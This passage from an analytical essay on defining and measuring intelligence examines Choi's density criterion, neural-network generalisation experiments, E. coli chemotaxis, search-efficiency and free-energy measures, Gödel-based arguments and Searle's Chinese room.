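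Independence is a bigger problem. The earlier version lets outputs be partly independent, since "a dog barks" and "a dog runs" share a subject. On that view, the 10²⁰⁰ products of 100-digit numbers are all built from about 100 basic facts, so the effective number of outputs is fixed. Choi says that every fixed algorithm would then have a constant density. He points out that the density of tables would still fall to 0, so the contrast between tables and algorithms would remain. But long multiplication would no longer meet his own criterion for knowing and would count, like the adding circuit, as merely computing.

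The criterion is too easy to meet if independence is a yes-or-no matter. Suppose a program that prints whatever someone types is 50 bits long. It has 10ⁿ possible outputs for n-digit inputs, and unrelated inputs give unrelated outputs. Its density is 3.3n/50, which at 100 digits is 6.6, eight times the density of long multiplication.

Choi could reply that the program does know how to copy. He allows in the earlier version that even a thermostat has some minimal knowledge of regulating temperature. The reply is consistent, but it makes knowing something very easy and doesn't explain why copying should score higher than multiplying.

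Another program multiplies correctly and then adds 1 to every answer. It has as many outputs as the correct program and is only a few bits longer. The earlier version accepts this case because it leaves correctness to whoever evaluates the answers, so a system that is always wrong can be "a powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer". That may be a fair description of the program, but a definition of intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals must depend on whether the answers are right.

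The later version tries to account for correctness with a quantity called contextuality. An output has high contextuality if a short program can produce it from its context, the outputs before it. This should penalise gibberish, which takes many bits to specify whatever the context. It is less good at catching systematic mistakes. If the context includes the question 12 × 12, for example, specifying 145 takes only slightly more information than specifying 144.

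### A calculator and a brain

A calculator's multiplication algorithm and a human brain both count as knowing their domains under Choi's criterion. The criterion is binary, so it can't rank them.

The density itself ranks the 800-bit program above a person, which is the wrong order. Choi mentions that a brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. If we allow one bit for each, a person who multiplies 10-digit numbers on paper has a density of about 7 × 10⁻¹³, compared with 0.08 for the program. Choi replies that brains have long descriptions because they store shortcuts that make them fast, and because they cover many domains. When a system covers several unrelated domains, he adds up the values of log N.

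Adding them doesn't solve the problem, because the description lengths add up too. Suppose we extend the multiplication program, which has a log₂ N of 66 for 10-digit numbers, with a 1,600-bit program for another domain that also has a log₂ N of 66. The combined density is 132/2,400, or 0.055, down from 0.08, even though the system can do everything it could before and more. Intelligence density is thus closer to compactness than to general ability. An examiner interested in breadth could report log N and C separately.

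The brain's score also depends on what we count. Choi holds that the domain determines the right level, just as nuclear physicists describe protons and chemists describe atoms. For conversation he counts neurons, putting their number at 10¹⁰, and for a cell's adaptation he counts molecules. Counting synapses instead of neurons changes the brain's density by a factor of 10,000. The level doesn't affect whether the density grows with the domain, but it does affect any comparison of a brain with a computer at a fixed size.

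Large language models are also a difficult case. The earlier version classes them as knowing, with sentence length as n. But a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt, and accepts prompts only up to a fixed length, has a finite number of possible replies, so n can't grow without bound. The later version measures the domain by the number of words or word-pieces the model generates, and so relies on running the model repeatedly. Choi says a large enough n will do in practice. That is reasonable for telling a program from a table, but whether a model counts as knowing then depends on how large n has to be.

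### What would refute the measure

Choi names two kinds of counterexample. One is a system whose density grows without limit but which nobody would call intelligent. The earlier version reports no known example. It rejects the pseudo-random number generator, a program that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed, because each number determines the next. This argument leaves out the seed. If the generator accepts seeds of any length and we treat the seed as its input, different seeds can produce outputs as unrelated as the seeds themselves.

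The later version concedes that a source of true randomness would pass. A device that tosses a coin n times has 2ⁿ possible results, and one run gives no help in predicting another. With the copying program, this makes a strong case that the criterion needs a further condition. (Choi also uses the criterion to answer John Searle's argument that following rules isn't enough for understanding, and a criterion that coins can meet is a weak foundation for that.)

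The other kind of counterexample is a system that everyone would call intelligent although its density falls to 0. Block's table is the natural candidate, and Choi answers that it is physically impossible. But people also know many things by storage alone. Someone who has memorised the capitals of 200 countries can't derive them from a rule, and we still say that she knows them. Choi's technical sense of "knowing" fits arithmetic much better than geography.

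Choi also suggests an empirical test. Researchers would measure the density of calculators, language models and people in restricted domains, and compare the results with human judgements of intelligence. If the two didn't correlate after allowing for biases such as anthropomorphism, the definition would need revision, though he adds that systematic disagreement might instead reveal biases in the judges. Unless the researchers decide beforehand which biases to correct for, they could explain away almost any result. No one has yet estimated N for a large language model at scale.

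### Generalisation in small worlds

Choi scores a finished system regardless of how it was made. A multiplication program that someone wrote and a neural network that learned to multiply get the same score if they generalise equally well and are equally long. He grants that one may have needed far more data than the other, a difference that Chollet's measure captures and his own leaves out. Measuring how efficiently a system uses data requires tasks whose novelty the experimenter can control.

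Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, built such tasks from puzzles like Sudoku. Each puzzle is a 6 × 6 grid with some cells blank. Every row and column must contain each number from 1 to 6 once, and the grid must also satisfy two to four rules chosen from a pool of 49. One rule might require the numbers on a diagonal to be all different. Another might require each number in row 6 to be three more than the number in the same column of row 1, wrapping around from 6 to 1. Each set of rules defines a "world", and each puzzle has exactly one solution.

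Three small neural networks, with 1.1 to 1.25 million adjustable parameters each, trained on 500 worlds with 2,000 puzzles per world. One network received no information about the extra rules. A second received a symbolic description of each rule, giving its type, position and offset, and whether it concerned rows or columns. The third saw two solved puzzles from the same world, much as in ARC. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each network completed without error.

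| What was new in the test | No rule information | Description | Two solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| A pairing of rules never seen together | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule whose components had all met in pairs | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule with components that had never met | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

In the last row, for example, the network's training had included rules that link rows and other rules about columns, but never a rule that links columns. The network then did worse with the description than with no information. Gangloff and Hůla repeated this comparison on six more selections of worlds. Each time, the network scored 9 to 17 points lower with the description than with no information, and 8 to 15 points higher with the solved examples.

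Their explanation is that the network came to depend on the description. A network that always receives a correct description never has to work out the rules from the grid, so it has no other way to solve the puzzle when the description contains an unfamiliar combination. To check this, they hid the description in a random half of the training puzzles. Accuracy on the unfamiliar rules rose from 34.6% to 58.8%, while accuracy on new combinations of familiar rules fell by about 2 points. This supports the explanation, though they didn't examine what happens inside the network.

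The experiment also bears on Chollet's claim that data can produce skill. When 228 of the 500 training worlds contained other rules linking columns, the description-based network's accuracy on the held-out rules rose from 34.6% to 79.0%. In a closely related test, doubling the number of training worlds without adding any such rules raised its accuracy only from 36.4% to 43.1%, still below that of the uninformed network. The content of the data mattered far more than the amount, which supports Chollet's decision to count relevant information rather than just the number of training examples.

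Gangloff and Hůla consider their worlds less tied to human habits than ARC, whose puzzles depend on how people see shapes and colours. They argue that a test built around people might miss an intelligence that surpassed humans in unfamiliar ways. The improvement is partial, since they chose most of their rules for their resemblance to Sudoku. They also tested only one type of network and no people, so the percentages don't show how the networks compare with humans. The small advantage of descriptions over examples in the first two rows depends on the length of training. With a different, shorter schedule, the gap on new combinations grew from 3 points to 19, because the network that learned from examples hadn't finished learning.

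The large drop within the description column is harder to dismiss, and it is a problem for any single generalisation score. Choi's criterion concerns what happens as a domain grows, but these worlds can grow in more than one way. The description-based network solves nearly all further puzzles from familiar worlds, but only about a third when the rules combine components that never appeared together in training. An examiner who reports that a system generalises therefore has to say what was new in the test.

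## Trying the definition on the simplest organisms

Bacteria cannot fill in a number grid, so a measure that includes them has to use tasks they already perform. Biologists understand one of these tasks, chemotaxis, in unusual detail. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, performs it by swimming towards higher concentrations of some chemicals and away from others.

### How *E. coli* steers

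*E. coli* has about six flagella, stiff filaments that turn like propellers. When they turn anticlockwise, they push the cell forward in a "run" of about a second. When they turn clockwise, the cell "tumbles" for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a new direction, on average about 60° from the old one. The cell controls when it tumbles but not which direction it takes next. If the concentration of an attractant rises during a run, the cell delays the next tumble. Runs towards higher concentrations therefore last longer, and the cell gradually drifts towards the source.

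As van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken explain in *Principles of Minimal Cognition* (2006), the cell has about 8,000 receptors, and two chemical pathways act on their signals. In one, which works in milliseconds, the receptors control an enzyme, CheA, which attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY. CheY with phosphate binds to the flagellar motors and makes a tumble more likely. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, so less CheY carries phosphate and the run continues.

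The other pathway takes seconds or minutes. Enzymes add or remove methyl groups on the receptors until receptor activity returns to normal. The cell therefore goes back to its usual rate of tumbling in any steady concentration. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* explains that the methyl groups also serve as a short-term memory, because their number reflects the concentration a few seconds ago.

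Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, showed that bacteria compare the current concentration of a chemical with an earlier one. They suddenly moved cells of *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*, from one uniform concentration to another. Because each solution was uniform, the cells had nothing to compare along their own length, but they still tumbled after a decrease and swam more smoothly after an increase.

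*Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) used tethered *E. coli* cells to measure how far back the comparison goes. The cell gives the past second a positive weight and the three seconds before it a negative weight, and responds to the difference. If the readings for the last four seconds are 10, 11, 12 and 13, the latest is 2 above the average of the earlier three, so the cell delays its tumble. If the reading stays at 50, the difference is 0 and the cell tumbles at its usual rate. Mutants that can't add or remove methyl groups respond to the past second but don't compare it with the earlier ones.

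An organism can follow a gradient without memory. Some bacteria that crawl over surfaces can compare concentrations across space, according to *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients*. A definition that required memory for minimal cognition might exclude these bacteria, although they do much the same thing as organisms that use memory to follow a gradient.

### What separates a bacterium from a thermostat

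In computational terms, the pathway estimates how fast the concentration is changing and filters out rapid fluctuations in the estimate. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* concludes that the cell needs this filter to perform at its best when its signals are noisy. This short description explains the behavior of the mutants, which have no stored value to subtract, and predicts responses to untested concentrations.

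Van Duijn and colleagues, however, call a purely computational understanding of bacterial behaviour incomplete, partly because it leaves out how the cell's rod-like shape helps keep it on course when water molecules jostle it. This is a good objection when explaining chemotaxis, but it matters less when scoring how well a cell does it, because a measure of ability can treat the cell's shape as part of the environment that determines what happens when the cell runs or tumbles.

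An ordinary thermostat reacts only to the present temperature, but engineers also build controllers that have memory, as bacteria do. Quanta Magazine (2019) describes three ways to correct an error: by its size, by its total over time, or by how fast it is changing. Many industrial controllers combine all three. Correcting by the total over time, called integral feedback, brings a system back exactly to its target. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, explain the bacterium's return to its usual tumbling rate in the same way. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* counts robust adaptation as an important feature of microbial "intelligence", and an industrial temperature controller that uses integral feedback also has this feature.

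A better reason for ranking the bacterium higher is the range of situations its rule can handle. A thermostat relies on a fixed connection between what it does and what happens next. If an electrician replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would go on cooling a cold room. The bacterium tries a direction, checks whether the concentration of food is rising and tries another if not, so its rule works wherever the food is. This reason doesn't depend on the bacterium being alive. Engineers build "extremum-seeking" controllers, which find the best setting by similar trials, and these should score as well as the bacterium on the same task.

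The two pathways give a single bacterium no way to learn that an attractant has become harmful, so the cell would keep swimming towards the attractant. In terms of universal intelligence, it resembles the agent that always goes up, whatever the environment rewards.

Legg and Hutter's formula also leaves open whether the attractant is an observation or a reward. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) tested cells with α-methyl-aspartate, which *E. coli* senses as an attractant but can't use as food. A cell that climbs a gradient of this chemical succeeds if the reward is attractant but gains nothing if the reward is nutrition.

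### How little the cell knows

The same researchers measured how quickly a cell gains information about whether its surroundings are improving. They tracked swimming cells and used a fluorescent signal to record CheA activity in hundreds of cells held still. Their figures imply that a cell gains about 0.035 bits per second in a gradient where the concentration rises by about half every millimetre. At that rate, it takes nearly half a minute to gain one bit, enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The cell tumbles more than 20 times in that time, so each decision rests on very weak evidence.

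Mattingly and colleagues also derived how fast any run-and-tumble swimmer could climb a gradient at a given information rate. This maximum speed rises with the square root of the information rate, so quadrupling the rate doubles the maximum speed. *E. coli* climbed at about 66% of its maximum.

The 66% figure takes the cell's poor information as given. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues later calculated, in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), how much a perfect sensor could learn from the molecules that reach the cell. In shallow gradients, *E. coli* captured about a hundredth of this amount or less, mainly because its own signalling is noisy. In the steepest gradient they considered, it captured about a tenth. If the square-root rule still applies, a hundred times the information would allow ten times the speed, so a cell that reaches 66% of the speed possible with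 its own information reaches only about 7% of the speed possible with a perfect sensor. Both percentages are correct, but an examiner who reports either has to say whether the cell's noisy receptors count as part of the cell or part of its circumstances.

### Where cognition might begin

These measurements show how well the cell climbs a gradient but don't settle whether doing so is cognition. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela counted all living things as cognitive, because every living thing keeps rebuilding itself and responds appropriately to its surroundings. Van Duijn and colleagues object that we still need to distinguish the cognitive processes of a rabbit from those of a carrot. Alvaro Moreno and his collaborators limit cognition to organisms with a nervous system, which carries signals between senses and muscles separately from the slower processes of metabolism.

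Van Duijn and colleagues place the limit between these two, at sensorimotor coordination. They argue that the bacterium's signalling pathways already do for it what a nervous system does for an animal. They contrast chemotaxis with another ability of *E. coli*, which normally feeds on glucose but switches on genes for digesting lactose when glucose is scarce and lactose is plentiful. That switch changes the cell's own chemistry, so they class it as metabolism. They regard chemotaxis as the simplest form of cognition because it moves the cell to a place where its chemistry works better.

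The distinction is clear but not computational. The lactose switch combines two inputs, roughly "lactose and not glucose", and produces a useful response. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the switch and gradient-following are both actions that may bring reward. Gradient-following alone doesn't mark the limit either, since *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition* describes self-propelled, non-living materials that follow gradients, avoid obstacles and coordinate in groups. Van Duijn and colleagues can exclude these materials by also requiring a metabolism that maintains the organism, but this requirement excludes every robot too.

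In *Differentiating Animality from Agency. Towards a Foundation for Cognition*, Keijzer (2006) raises another problem for these views. If cognition begins wherever perception and action are linked, we still have to say which linked systems are agents. He also finds it hard to see how agency could come in degrees, since people either describe a system as an agent or don't.

Pamela Lyon bases her definition of cognition on what living things need. As quoted by Chis-Ciure and Levin in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), it covers the mechanisms by which an organism becomes familiar with its surroundings, values them and interacts productively with them to survive, grow and reproduce. In *The Human Stain*, Lyon and Keijzer criticise the opposite approach, which takes human brains as the model of cognition. Lyon's definition explains why food matters to a bacterium while temperature means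 nothing to a thermostat. But it applies only to organisms, so it can't define the low end of a scale with a machine at the top.

Michael Levin applies the idea of goal-directedness to cells and tissues as well as whole organisms. He relies on William James's idea that intelligence means reaching a fixed goal by variable means. His main example is the planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head. After researchers alter the pattern of voltages across its tissues, the worm looks normal and has one head, but it grows two if it is later cut, and does so again after further cuts. Chis-Ciure and Levin conclude that the pattern represents the body the tissues will build after an injury, which may differ from the current one.

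This is good evidence that tissue stores a target, but a thermostat stores one too. If someone turns the dial up in July, the new setting has no effect until winter. Another flatworm experiment fits James's idea better. Barium chloride destroys the worm's head, but within 37 days the worm grows a new one that tolerates the chemical. Its ancestors probably never encountered anything like barium chloride.

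The definitions give different answers for three simple cases:

| Cognition begins with | Lactose switch | Chemotaxis | Light-seeking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life (Maturana and Varela) | Yes | Yes | No |
| A nervous system (Moreno) | No | No | No |
| Sensorimotor coordination in a living thing (van Duijn and colleagues) | No | Yes | No |
| Mechanisms that serve an organism's needs (Lyon) | Probably | Yes | No |
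| Reaching goals at any scale (Levin) | Probably | Yes | Possibly |

### The case against stretching the word

Chis-Ciure and Levin also discuss criticism from Fred Adams, who accuses researchers in this field of using words such as "learning" and "decision" loosely. He thinks real cognition requires internal states that represent something, represent it in a particular way, and can be false. For example, a person can believe that the morning star is bright without believing it of the evening star, though both are Venus. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that the flatworm's voltage pattern has basic forms of these features, since cells interpret it and sometimes make mistakes. The comparison seems weakest for representing one thing in two ways, because a worm with two possible growth targets has two different targets rather than two ways of representing the same one.

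Carrie Figdor objects that biologists identify a function partly by its evolutionary history, so we can't assign "memory" to distant species merely because something in them plays a similar role. That history matters for classifying organisms, but a computational definition has to reject this requirement because machines have no evolutionary history and so couldn't be compared with organisms.

Evidence about learning bears more directly on intelligence. Loy and colleagues reviewed experiments that tested single-celled organisms for associative learning, the kind Pavlov's dogs showed when they learned to link a bell with food. They found that the evidence had clear limits and that some results didn't replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that such experiments are difficult, but they point to other results and suggest that researchers may need to broaden their criteria. Broadening the criteria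 after a failed replication would make it much harder to refute the claim that these organisms learn by association.

Facchin, in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, doubts that anyone can settle the general question yet, because cognitive scientists have not agreed on a set of conditions that picks out all and only cases of cognition. A scale of intelligence doesn't need such a set, as long as it measures a quantity that means the same for every system on it.

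### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin propose such a quantity. They treat any problem as a search and compare the organism with a blind searcher that moves at random:

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_blind is the expected cost of reaching the goal at random, and τ_agent is the organism's expected cost. An organism that does no better than chance has a K of 0. One that reaches the goal at a hundredth of the random cost has a K of 2, and each additional point means the cost is ten times lower.

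The resources used by the two searchers can be compared only within a specified problem space, which has five parts: the possible states, the moves between them, the moves that are impossible, a way to value states, and how far ahead the searcher can look. The blind searcher must search the same space and use the same amount of resources as the other searcher for any given move. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that resource use should be measured in physical units such as energy, but they use time in both of their examples.

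*Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba, crawls towards a chemical called cyclic AMP 100 micrometres (µm) away, or ten cell lengths. A cell that wanders at random spreads out at 30 to 40 µm² per minute. Chis-Ciure and Levin divide the distance squared by this rate to estimate that a blind search would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the real journey at about 100 seconds, so the amoeba is 150 to 200 times as efficient as a blind search, and K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

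They note that another common formula would halve the blind time and lower K by 0.3. Both formulas also assume a barrier behind the cell, because without one a random walker takes infinitely long on average to reach a given point. The 100-second figure is also doubtful, because they describe the amoeba as extending a 3 µm protrusion every 15 seconds. If each protrusion moves the cell forward by its full length, the journey takes 500 seconds and K falls to about 1.5.

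The distance affects K more than any of these details. At ten times the distance, the blind search takes a hundred times as long and the directed journey only ten times as long, so K rises by 1 even though the amoeba is the same.

*E. coli* shows how large this effect is. Figures from Mattingly and colleagues imply that the bacterium spreads randomly at about 180 µm² per second and drifts up the steepest gradient they used at about 1.7 µm per second. If the gradient stays equally steep, the same method gives a K of about 0 for a source 0.1 mm away, 1 at 1 mm, and 2 at 1 cm.

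**The flatworm.** About 2,700 genes change their activity in a worm that has adapted to barium. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm needed the right combination of ten, and calculate the rest as follows:

1. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700.
2. The worm has about 10⁵ stem cells, and each could try one combination per division, or about every 30 hours.
3. Trying every combination once would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, which is far longer than the age of the universe.
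4. The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds.
5. The ratio is about 2 × 10²¹, so K is about 21.

At one point they mistakenly describe this saving as "ten-billion-fold", but ten billion is only 10¹⁰. They call the estimate conservative because the worm could have changed other genes too. However, K depends heavily on the number ten, which they chose for the sake of the calculation.

| Organism | Assumption | K |
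|---|---|---|
| Amoeba | As published, target at 0.1 mm | 2.2 to 2.3 |
| Amoeba | Slower crawl, target at 0.1 mm | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Amoeba | Target at 1 mm | 3.2 to 3.3 |
| *E. coli* | Target at 0.1 mm | About 0 |
| *E. coli* | Target at 1 cm | About 2 |
| Flatworm | Five genes must change | 8.6 |
| Flatworm | Ten genes, as published | 21 |
| Flatworm | Twenty genes must change | 44 |

The blind searcher in the flatworm example also gets no feedback until it has all ten genes right. If each useful change helped a little by itself, a simple procedure could test the 2,700 genes separately and keep whatever worked. The stem cells could do this in a single round of 30 hours, which would give a K of nearly 23, higher than the worm's 21. The worm's problem may simply have been easier than picking ten genes at once, so its K doesn't show that it searches cleverly.

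By the same reasoning, thermostats can score highly. If an office block has 100 rooms, each with a heater that should be either on or off, a blind search has to find the one correct setting out of 2¹⁰⁰. A hundred thermostats reach it immediately, so their K is about 30, well above the flatworm's.

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is always relative to a problem space. For a small piece of cortex with 10,000 neurons, they note that a blind search could range over connection strengths, firing rates or individual spikes, and that each choice gives a different K. They rightly regard it as a virtue of K that researchers have to state such choices openly, and K is a reasonable way to compare two amoebas that face the same gradient. But its dependence on the problem space undermines their hope of placing amoebas, flatworms and vertebrate brains on the same axis, because the amoeba's K of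 2 and the flatworm's K of 21 come from different spaces and different kinds of baseline.

They also say that K adds up across the stages of a task. This is true only if the stages' ratios multiply, which they don't in a simple sequence. If each of two stages takes 100 units of effort at random and 1 for the organism, the totals are 200 and 2, so K for the whole task is 2, whereas adding the K of each stage gives 4.

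### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues propose a principle that is meant to cover cells, brains and artificial agents. An organism can survive only in a limited range of conditions, so it has to avoid observations that would be very improbable for a creature of its kind. Friston treats the organism as if it had a model of how hidden causes produce its observations, and says that it minimises a quantity called variational free energy:

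F = −log₂ p(o) + D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

The first term is the surprise of an observation o, which is large when o is improbable under the model. The second measures how far the organism's beliefs q about the hidden state s are from those it should hold after seeing o. It is never negative, so free energy is at least as large as surprise.

Suppose a swimming cell's model assigns equal probability to heading uphill and downhill, and predicts a rising concentration 80% of the time when the cell is going uphill and 20% when it is going downhill. A rising reading then has a probability of 50%, so its surprise is 1 bit. If the cell still assigns equal probability to the two directions after the reading, the second term is 0.32 bits and the free energy is 1.32 bits. If it raises the probability of uphill to 80%, the second term falls to zero and the free energy to 1 bit. The cell can also act to bring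 about the observations its model predicts. Friston calls this combination of updating beliefs and acting "active inference".

A well-known objection is that an organism that wanted to avoid surprise would sit in a dark room, where nothing happens. Supporters reply that an animal's model predicts food and company, so a dark room would soon be very surprising. The reply works, but it shows how much freedom the theory allows. Whatever an organism does, someone can choose expectations that its behaviour fulfils, just as they can say that a thermostat "expects" 20°C.

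Friston accepts that nobody can falsify the principle itself, and compares it to the principle of stationary action in physics, which provides a way to write down theories. In his view, the tests apply to specific models built with it. In 2023, Takuya Isomura, Friston and colleagues tested one such model by stimulating cultures of rat neurons with mixtures of two hidden signals. The neurons came to respond selectively to one signal or the other, and the free-energy model correctly predicted how their connections would change. Drugs that altered the neurons' excitability disrupted this process in a way that matched a change in the model's prior beliefs.

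This is evidence for that model of those neurons. But a failed test would have counted only against the model, so success gives limited support to the claim that the same principle governs bacteria and advanced machines. The analogy with physics is also weak in one respect, because physicists have found exact models that account for a vast range of measurements with few adjustable parameters, while a biologist who applies the free-energy principle usually has to supply a new model for each organism.

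Free energy wouldn't work as a score for intelligence even if the free energy principle were true of everything. Chis-Ciure and Levin suggest using it to value the states in a problem space, where lower is better for the organism. But each organism has its own model. A scientist puzzled by an experiment has more surprise to deal with than a bacterium in an unchanging broth, but she isn't less intelligent.

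### Intelligence as prediction

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argues for a similar continuity in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He holds that life is computational from the start and that intelligence is fundamentally prediction, including of the effects of one's own actions. In his view, more complex intelligences arise when simpler ones join, as cells did in the first animals. Language models are important to his case because their basic training is next-word prediction, yet they acquire many abilities that nobody trained separately.

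His view includes influencing the future as well as foreseeing it, so it avoids Chen's complaint that prediction alone ignores action. It also fits *E. coli* fairly well, because prolonging a run when the concentration is rising makes sense only if the concentration will probably go on rising. We can estimate how far ahead this implicit prediction reaches from the measurements of Mattingly and colleagues. Because of tumbles and jostling, a cell's present direction largely stops predicting its future direction after a second or two, so its current information is of little use five seconds later.

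The evidence from language models is less direct. Training a system to predict can produce general ability, but that doesn't mean general ability consists of prediction, just as skipping rope can make someone a better boxer though boxing doesn't consist of skipping. Agüera y Arcas can answer that planning, perception and chess all involve predicting something. But the more processes count as prediction, the less the theory rules out, which is much the same problem the free-energy principle has.

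Counting correctly predicted bits wouldn't provide a common scale either. A program that predicts the next frame of a traffic camera may handle millions of bits per second, while *E. coli* navigates using a few hundredths of a bit per second. The difference comes mostly from how much data each receives. We would need to know which predictions matter, and that depends on a system's goals.

### Carrying the measures up to people

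Search efficiency is the easiest of these measures to apply to people, but it can misrank their intelligence. A lock with a four-digit code takes 10,000 random tries on average if the searcher may repeat codes. Someone who reads the code from a note needs one try and has a K of 4. Someone who works it out in ten tries by listening to the mechanism has a K of only 3, though we would normally say that this person shows more intelligence. K doesn't distinguish a stored answer from a discovered one, so it doesn't exclude the lookup table. This is easy to miss with the bacterium because evolution supplied the rule long before the measurement began.

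The bacterium's speed, as a percentage of the maximum its information allows, is easier to apply to other systems. A person could do the bacterium's task on a screen that shows a noisy reading every second, with a single button for "tumble". The experimenters would know how much information the readings contained, so the percentage would mean the same for the person, the bacterium and a computer program. But it would measure only skill at climbing gradients, and a short program that applied the best rule could do at least as well as any person. Adding other tasks would bring the test closer to measuring intelligence, but the theory of chemotaxis doesn't determine which tasks to add or how much each should count.

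## Testing the claim that cognition exceeds computation

Adding tasks to a test helps only if computational terms can describe the abilities that matter. Several philosophers and biologists argue that computational terms can't describe these abilities, because people, or all living things, do something no program can do.

If cognition does exceed computation, the problem for a computational definition of intelligence is smaller than it first appears. Legg and Hutter's measure scores any policy, including one that no program can carry out. A finite table could score almost as high as AIXI, which is uncomputable. Similarly, if each turn allows a limited number of observations and actions, some table would come as close as we like to the score of a person whose thinking no program could reproduce, though that table might be far too large to build. An argument that cognition exceeds computation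 therefore establishes a limit on what machines can achieve only if it also shows that no program of a practical size comes close to that person's score.

### Gödel's theorem

Mathematicians have proved that no program can do certain tasks. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When we give D its own text, H's output about D is wrong in either case, so H can't exist.

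Rapaport (2022) argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a mathematical or logical proof like this could show that cognition isn't computable. The philosopher John Lucas had offered something close to one in 1961, based on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem is about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that any consistent system of the usual kind that includes basic arithmetic has a statement it can neither prove nor disprove. Roughly, this statement, G, is "This system can't prove G". If G were false, the system could prove it, and so could prove a falsehood. So if the system proves only truths, G is true and the system can't prove it.

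Lucas argued as follows:

1. A computer that proves theorems works as a formal system.
2. If it is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a statement G that it can't prove.
3. We can see that G is true.
4. No computer is therefore a complete model of the mind.

The physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of this argument in 1989, but most logicians reject it. The trouble is in step 3, because Gödel proved only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the computer can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, we have to know that the system is consistent, and Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. A mathematician may have good reasons to believe that a small, well-studied system is consistent. But to show that no computer models her own mind, she would have to know that a system as complicated as all her mathematical thinking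 contains no contradiction.

Nobody knows this about any person, and there are reasons to doubt it. Gottlob Frege, one of the most careful logicians of the nineteenth century, built a system for arithmetic in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction. Lucas could answer that he means the mind at its best, with its errors corrected, but that describes an ideal mathematician, and we have no evidence that any real mathematician has the same abilities.

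A second computer can also prove the first computer's G if it has the first one's consistency as an axiom. The second computer then has a statement of its own that it can't prove, but a person might have one too. Turing suggested in 1951 that mathematicians couldn't sometimes find an entirely new method without also making mistakes. If so, a machine that is allowed to make mistakes might find new methods too. Gödel's theorem wouldn't apply to such a machine in the same way, because the theorem covers only consistent systems.

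Lucas's conclusion is about ability, since people prove theorems. But each machine fails to prove a statement constructed from its own rules, and that failure barely lowers its score on a test that covers many environments.

### The Chinese room

In his 1980 Chinese room argument, John Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a Chinese text and questions about it. The man looks up the symbols in the rulebook, follows its instructions for writing other symbols, and passes these out. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. A computer also manipulates symbols by rules, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

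The "systems reply" is that the man is only one part of the system, and the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese. Rapaport points out that a computer's processor, similarly, can't add without a program. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and still wouldn't know what the marks meant. Supporters can reply that his head would then contain two systems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Here each side is relying on its own idea of what understanding is.

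Choi thinks the systems reply fails because it gives no way to locate or measure the understanding. He argues that the rulebook must contain a method for addition, such as adding column by column and carrying. A visitor might ask in Chinese for 7,823 + 4,567, or for the sum of any other two numbers, and no finite book can list the answers to infinitely many such questions. Choi concludes that the rulebook itself has the knowledge, which its author put there and which now works without the author.

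The appeal to infinity is too strong, because no visitor has time to ask about every number, and native speakers make mistakes in very long sums. The conclusion still holds, because a list of even fairly short conversations would be too large to exist. But Searle can accept it, because his rulebook was always a set of rules. Choi also claims to refute the premise that syntax (rules for handling symbols) isn't sufficient for semantics (meaning). He limits this claim to areas where someone can specify which answers are correct, and he takes meaning there to be the choice and arrangement of functions that produce those answers. Searle would reject this account of meaning. The limitation also excludes much of ordinary conversation, such as consoling a friend.

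Even if Searle is right about understanding, his argument doesn't show any limit on ability. He stipulates that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so both would get the same score on any test of those answers. If he is right, a system can have the ability without understanding anything, which is a good reason to measure ability and understanding separately. The man in the room would fail a test with a time limit, since a program that needs a trillion steps per answer would take him more than 30,000 years at one step a second. But he would fail only because he is slow, and a computer could run the same program quickly.

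Searle also held that thought requires the causal powers of a brain. He denied that a simulated brain made of beer cans, levers and windmills would think, even if it appeared to. Rapaport objects that Searle identifies the brain's causal powers only as the ones that produce perception, learning, understanding and so on, which doesn't explain why beer cans couldn't have them. If the beer cans behaved as a person does, they would also have all of a person's abilities.

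### New uses for a brick

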